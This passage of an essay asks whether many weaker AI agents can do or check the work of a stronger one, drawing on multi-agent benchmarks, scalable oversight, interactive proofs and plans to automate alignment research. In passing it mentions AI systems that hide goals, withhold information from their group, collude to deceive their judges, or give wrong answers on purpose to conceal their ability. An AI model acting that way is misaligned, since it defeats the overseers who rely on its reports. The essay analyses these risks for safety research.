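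On average, the teams did about as well as single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate fell from 57% to as little as 17%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that everyone could already see, then used up its budget on messages.

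Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when a single agent already did well, and they estimated that extra agents stop helping once the single agent's success rate reaches about 45%. They got this figure from a statistical model fitted to all the results. In the model, the benefit of more agents is 0.040 when the single agent has an average score, and it falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation that score rises. The benefit therefore reaches zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to the 45% success rate.

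The downward trend is much better supported than the exact threshold. The 95% interval for the first term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are consistent with no benefit for an average single agent. Across that interval, the threshold ranges from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. In one exception to the trend, on a set of office tasks, debating teams beat single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time, though only by about 6% in relative terms. In the published version, Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of their validation cases, but they call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

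Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives three reasons why any such threshold is hard to establish. Scores cannot go above 100%, so a team has little room to improve on an agent that already does well. The single agent's score also depends on which task and model the researchers chose, and those choices could affect the value of teamwork in other ways. In Kim's results, for example, single agents scored low on financial analysis, which divides easily, and higher on the Minecraft task, which doesn't. Finally, researchers can blame teamwork for a failure only if a single agent does at least as well without using more computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break in results from several published studies and found none.

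A simple model shows how a threshold could still arise. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 9% of the wrong answers and spoils 11% of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards 9/(9 + 11), or 45%, wherever it started. Discussion would therefore help agents that started below 45% and harm those that started above it. The threshold, like the repair ratio, depends on how many new errors come with each correction. If a checker blocked nine out of ten harmful changes, the threshold would rise to 89%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the ratio between the two rates to reproduce the 45% figure and does not treat the model as evidence that the threshold is real.

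*PACE* mainly examines the comparison researchers use when they claim that a team helps. A debate among five agents over several rounds uses far more computing power than one agent answering once, so it may win only because it had more tries. In results from nine published studies, 123 teams seemed to beat a single try and could also be compared with repeated separate tries. Of those 123, 53 did not beat the repeated tries. In one study, a single try was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five agents who never communicated 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were designed to question claims about teams, so these results are probably less favorable to teams than those in the literature as a whole.

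When all the agents see the same information, messages can't add anything new about the answer and can only prompt the agents to think more. Messages ought to matter more when each agent has a different part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles whose clues were divided among five copies of a small model, llama3.1:8b. One copy that saw all the clues solved 92.5% of the puzzles. The five copies with divided clues solved only 18% after a debate, which was worse than choosing at random among the four options. Every copy mentioned all of its own clues in just 6% of the puzzles, so the full set of clues rarely came up in the debate.

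Larger teams may do better if they organise their communication well. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents post findings to a shared store and cite the ones they found useful, which helps other agents see what is worth reading. No agent has a fixed job, so one that fails posts nothing. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the diminishing returns in other systems to agents having to read too much. The relay programmer who spent his ten minutes on a ten-page document had the same complaint.

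More capable agents don't always work together better either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports an experiment in which agents were told to earn as much as possible for their group. Groups using OpenAI's o3 earned 17% of the possible maximum, while groups using the weaker o3-mini earned 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

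A hard barrier is a limit on what even a well-organised team could do. Two agents could always match one if the second did nothing, so when two do worse than one, they are poorly organised and do not necessarily lack ability. Kim's experiment also gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team got less of it. That comparison suits a company deciding how to spend its money, but the argument about hard barriers allows the weaker agents as much labour as they like, and this experiment never gave a team more computing in total than a single agent had.

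It also matters whether the agents are copies of each other. The theory in *Raven* gives conditions under which a team can reliably do tasks that none of its members could do alone on the same budget. The members need different strengths, they must hand over work in a form the next one can use, and errors in planning and execution must stay small. Copies of one model may not have different strengths to combine.

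### Known proofs and new methods

Whether extra agents help seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. For example, a large team of AI agents could be asked to rewrite a long published proof in a formal language, so that a program can check every line. Or it could be asked to invent a method for training AI models that works as well as the best one human researchers have found, without having seen theirs.

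Mathematicians have already found the proof, so the agents start with a known route and can divide the work along it. They still have to work out the many steps that a published proof leaves out, but they don't have to discover that the theorem is true or come up with the main ideas.

Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents on the proof teams did not have to discover that the theorems were true or find the main ideas, and they could divide the work along a known route. They still had to fill in the many steps that a published proof leaves out, and the work on finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

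Agents looking for a new training method have to pay for an experiment to learn whether an idea works, and then interpret the result correctly. Nobody has divided the problem into parts for them, and they may have no way to tell whether a half-finished idea is on the right track.

If a team finished the proof but failed to find the training method, we could conclude little about hard barriers from that alone. We would also need to know how well a single, slightly stronger agent did at each job, and whether more of the weaker agents, or a thousand times as much money for experiments, would have changed the result.

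## What the answer means for checking work by stronger minds

Carlsmith raised the puzzle about IQ 999 and IQ 1000 because scalable oversight relies on weaker but more trusted judges, such as people helped by older models, to decide whether a stronger system's work is good and safe. A hard barrier could mean that no number of these judges is enough. But oversight could sometimes succeed despite a hard barrier, and it could also fail for other reasons.

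### How far a budget reaches

Even without hard barriers, if each one-point step in IQ doubled the number of agents needed, replacing one agent of IQ 1000 would take 2^900 agents of IQ 100. The transitivity argument would be correct but of no practical use, because nobody could run that many agents.

How far up the ladder a company can reach depends on its budget and on how many more agents each point requires. If each point requires twice as many agents, a company that can run about a million copies of a model (2^20) can match an agent 20 points higher. If each point required only 10% more agents, the same million copies could match an agent 145 points higher. At 1% more per point, they would cover all 900 points with many copies to spare. So for anyone with a limited budget, the increase per point matters more than whether a hard barrier exists somewhere on the ladder. Nobody has measured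 that increase for real systems, and it probably varies a great deal from task to task.

### Too many actions to check

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that people often reason badly about oversight because they neglect how much work it takes. He thinks an AI that takes a huge number of actions is a more central case than the one people tend to imagine, in which an extremely powerful AI does something too subtle for any human to understand. People could understand any one of the actions if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on all of them.

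Suppose AI agents propose 100,000 changes to a company's software each week, and 50 people each spend 40 hours a week reviewing them. That leaves 72 seconds per change. If finding a well-hidden security flaw takes 24 hours of work, the reviewers can investigate only 83 changes a week. If one change each week is harmful, 83 chosen at random will include it less than once in a thousand weeks on average. But if a weaker, trusted model picked the 83 most suspicious changes and included the harmful one half the time, the reviewers would catch it in half of those weeks. The weaker model would not have to write the software or explain the flaw.

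Shlegeris grants that if an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole project, it makes no difference whether unlimited money would make the check possible. However, he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a project would miss a dangerous action by such a system if it spent its entire budget on checking that action, but very plausible that it would miss it if it gave the action only the few minutes that each one normally gets.

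How long a company can spend judging each action depends partly on how many judgements it needs to train its model. Ten million judgements at one minute each take about 167,000 hours. If a more capable model could learn as much from 10,000 judgements, the company could spend nearly 17 hours on each with the same hours. Shlegeris thinks people often overlook this possibility when they imagine future oversight.

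He also distinguishes having too few judgements from getting them too late. Hiring more reviewers solves the first problem but not always the second. If a review takes one person a day and reviewers can't split the work, an AI agent will still wait a day for it, even with a thousand reviewers.

### Judging an answer one could not produce

Carlsmith also suggested that weaker agents might be able to judge work they couldn't do themselves. We can prove this in some cases. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to her, and a stranger she doesn't trust says that one is red and the other green. She shows him a ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. She then shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times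 in a row is about one in a million.

No number of people with the same colour blindness could see the difference, however long they looked, but one of them can confirm it in a few minutes by testing a stranger who says he sees it. A hard barrier to finding an answer is therefore not always a hard barrier to judging it. But the test can't rule out a difference, because a stranger who wanted to hide one could give wrong answers on purpose.

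Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of questions, including which player would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides played perfectly. The party that knows the answer may need an astronomical amount of computing to find it, while the checker needs only random numbers and a modest amount of arithmetic. Given unlimited time, the checker could have worked out the answer alone, so Shamir's theorem overcomes a limit on computing time.

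In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, considers whether something similar could help a child choose an adult to trust. He uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some only want to please the child, and others want to steal the money. The child may be unable to tell them apart in an interview. But if the candidates criticised one another, the child might only have to check some basic facts.

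Suppose one candidate adds up 1,024 payments in the company's accounts and another says the total is wrong. The child asks each of them for the running total after payment 512. If they agree on it, their disagreement begins in the second half. Otherwise it begins in the first. Each question halves the payments in dispute, so after ten questions only one is left, and the child can settle the dispute by adding that payment to the last running total they agreed on. This works as long as one of the two candidates is honest and adds correctly.

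Most disputes about running a company can't be settled by arithmetic. If one adult says that another is deceiving the child and the other denies it, Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could work out the truth. The adults might also cooperate to deceive the child. To make this harder, he suggests using AI systems that differ enough from one another to have trouble coordinating.

Mice can't follow an argument between critics, but they can judge some results. If someone shows a mouse the route through a maze it could never have solved, the mouse can still tell whether there is cheese at the end. General relativity has no result that a mouse could judge in this way. How well the IQ 999 systems can check the IQ 1000 system's work depends largely on whether it comes with a proof, a working machine or some other result they can test.

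### Research without a clear test

Scientific research often has no such result, at least for a long time. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers whether AI systems could take over the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. He is fairly optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking about whether the arguments are right. His standard examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

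Carlsmith also doubts that AI help would enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. This seems right in practice, but it is weak evidence for a hard barrier, because the workers lack years of physics training that a fair test would have to provide. An employer who needs an answer by Friday doesn't have time to train them, and so can't rely on their judgment whether or not a hard barrier exists.

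Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a more worrying kind of task, which has no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to use. Researchers can't test the system where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and then have to judge how much these show about its behaviour elsewhere.

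Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a model's research contains 100 kinds of error, and its reviewers notice 90 of them. If the company trains the model to win the reviewers' approval, those 90 may disappear. The research will then be better, but the reviewers will not notice any of the errors that remain. Imperfect tests also limit what repeated tries can achieve, but this problem is worse because the training itself selects for errors that the checker misses.

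Dividing the task into smaller questions might help, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of those questions will still be matters of judgement. For instance, experts may disagree about how far results from a model deliberately made to misbehave apply to a different model. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is still worthwhile if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but they regard how often that is true as an open question.

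*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make one such judgement by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one at least two points above the other.

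The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Every other model's score was close enough to 50% to be luck. Baig and colleagues compared the confident researcher's choices with other researchers' scores and estimated that experienced people would agree 77% of the time. Judging the proposals doesn't seem to have been easier than writing them, since one model wrote them all, including the ones the researchers liked, but hardly any model could tell which ones those were.

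If 101 copies of Fable 5 were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models often chose the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Copies that share this habit would mostly make the same mistakes, so a vote would not remove them.

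Fable 5 scored 60% when it reasoned at length, up from 48% when it reasoned briefly. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote relatively little and could not search the web. The test therefore measures quick, low-effort judgements more than the best that either could do.

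The researchers' preferences are also an unreliable standard. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, their choices agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Even a model that always agreed with them might not pick out the proposals that would lead to good research. Someone would have to carry out the proposals to find out which ones do.

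Models have done much better when they could run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems. On each problem, the model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 87%.

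Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in August 2026 that AI agents could also reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods still worked on a separate test and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. Public tests can measure all ten kinds of behaviour, so the agents could check whether a method worked.

These results fit Carlsmith's distinction between research that experiments can check and research that they can't. He proposes using AI systems to do a great deal of the first kind, partly to find better ways of judging the second. Bowkis and colleagues suggest one such experiment, which would test whether a method of oversight brings non-experts closer to the right answers on questions that only experts can answer reliably.

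### Building one level at a time

Another way to avoid needing 2^900 agents is to have the agents at each level help build the next, so that people can copy the new agents and use them for the following step. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan of this kind. Many copies of one AI system work with human researchers to figure out how to make its successor safe and to estimate the chance that the successor is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company starts using the successor, which then helps assess the system after it.

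With this plan, the total number of agents is the sum of those needed at each step, not the product. If each step takes 1,000 agents, 900 steps take 900,000, whereas a chain of replacements would take 1,000^900. The plan doesn't require team matching, because no weaker team has to do a stronger team's work. It relies on indirect reach, so people end up depending on systems far more capable than the ones they started with.

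The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each step is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 900 steps, it is about 1 in 8,500. To have a 90% chance of completing all 900, the researchers would need each step to be about 99.99% reliable.

In the transitivity argument, smaller steps make each premise easier to accept and have no downside, but here they may not help. If a ten-point step is ten times as risky as a one-point step, the total risk is about the same either way. Smaller steps reduce the total only if the risk per step shrinks faster than the step size. Part of the risk might not shrink at all. For example, every assessment might have a 0.5% chance of passing a dangerous system, however similar it is to the previous one. Ninety steps of ten points would then have a 64% chance of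 success, but 900 steps of one point would have only a 1% chance.

A later system might discover an earlier mistake, which would make the chain safer than this calculation suggests. Science often corrects itself this way. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a company might start using a system it had wrongly judged safe, and the system could cause harm before anyone noticed the error. A system with a hidden goal would also have a reason not to report any mistakes it found.

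The researchers may think each step is more reliable than it is, because their evidence isn't independent. Suppose ten papers all conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think copies of one AI system are especially likely to produce evidence with shared flaws, because they have the same training. They argue that existing oversight methods don't deal with this satisfactorily when they combine the answers to smaller questions.

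### Which conclusions need a hard barrier

A company can't properly check a new model before its planned release if the check would take more reviewers, time or money than the company has. That is enough to justify delaying the release or restricting what the model may do, whether or not a billion more reviewers could have checked it.

The claim that weaker judges could *never* check some kind of work requires a hard barrier to judging it. The colour-blind person's test shows that it isn't enough for the judges to be unable to produce the work. The claim that building one level at a time must fail requires a level at which no number of agents could build a successor and establish that it was safe. Carlsmith allows for this possibility. He says research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough to make superintelligence safe, no matter how much of it is done, even if the researchers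 worked up to it through systems of intermediate ability. In that case, he thinks people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

Undetected errors are a danger even if neither kind of barrier exists. Weaker judges might miss a mistake they could find in an afternoon, because they have no reason to look where it is.

Cheaper AI labour may not be enough to make checking affordable. If a check costs a thousand times too much and the price of AI labour halves every year, the check will be affordable in about ten years. But the systems that need checking will improve over the same period. If the work needed to check the newest system doubles every year, the cost of checking it will stay the same.
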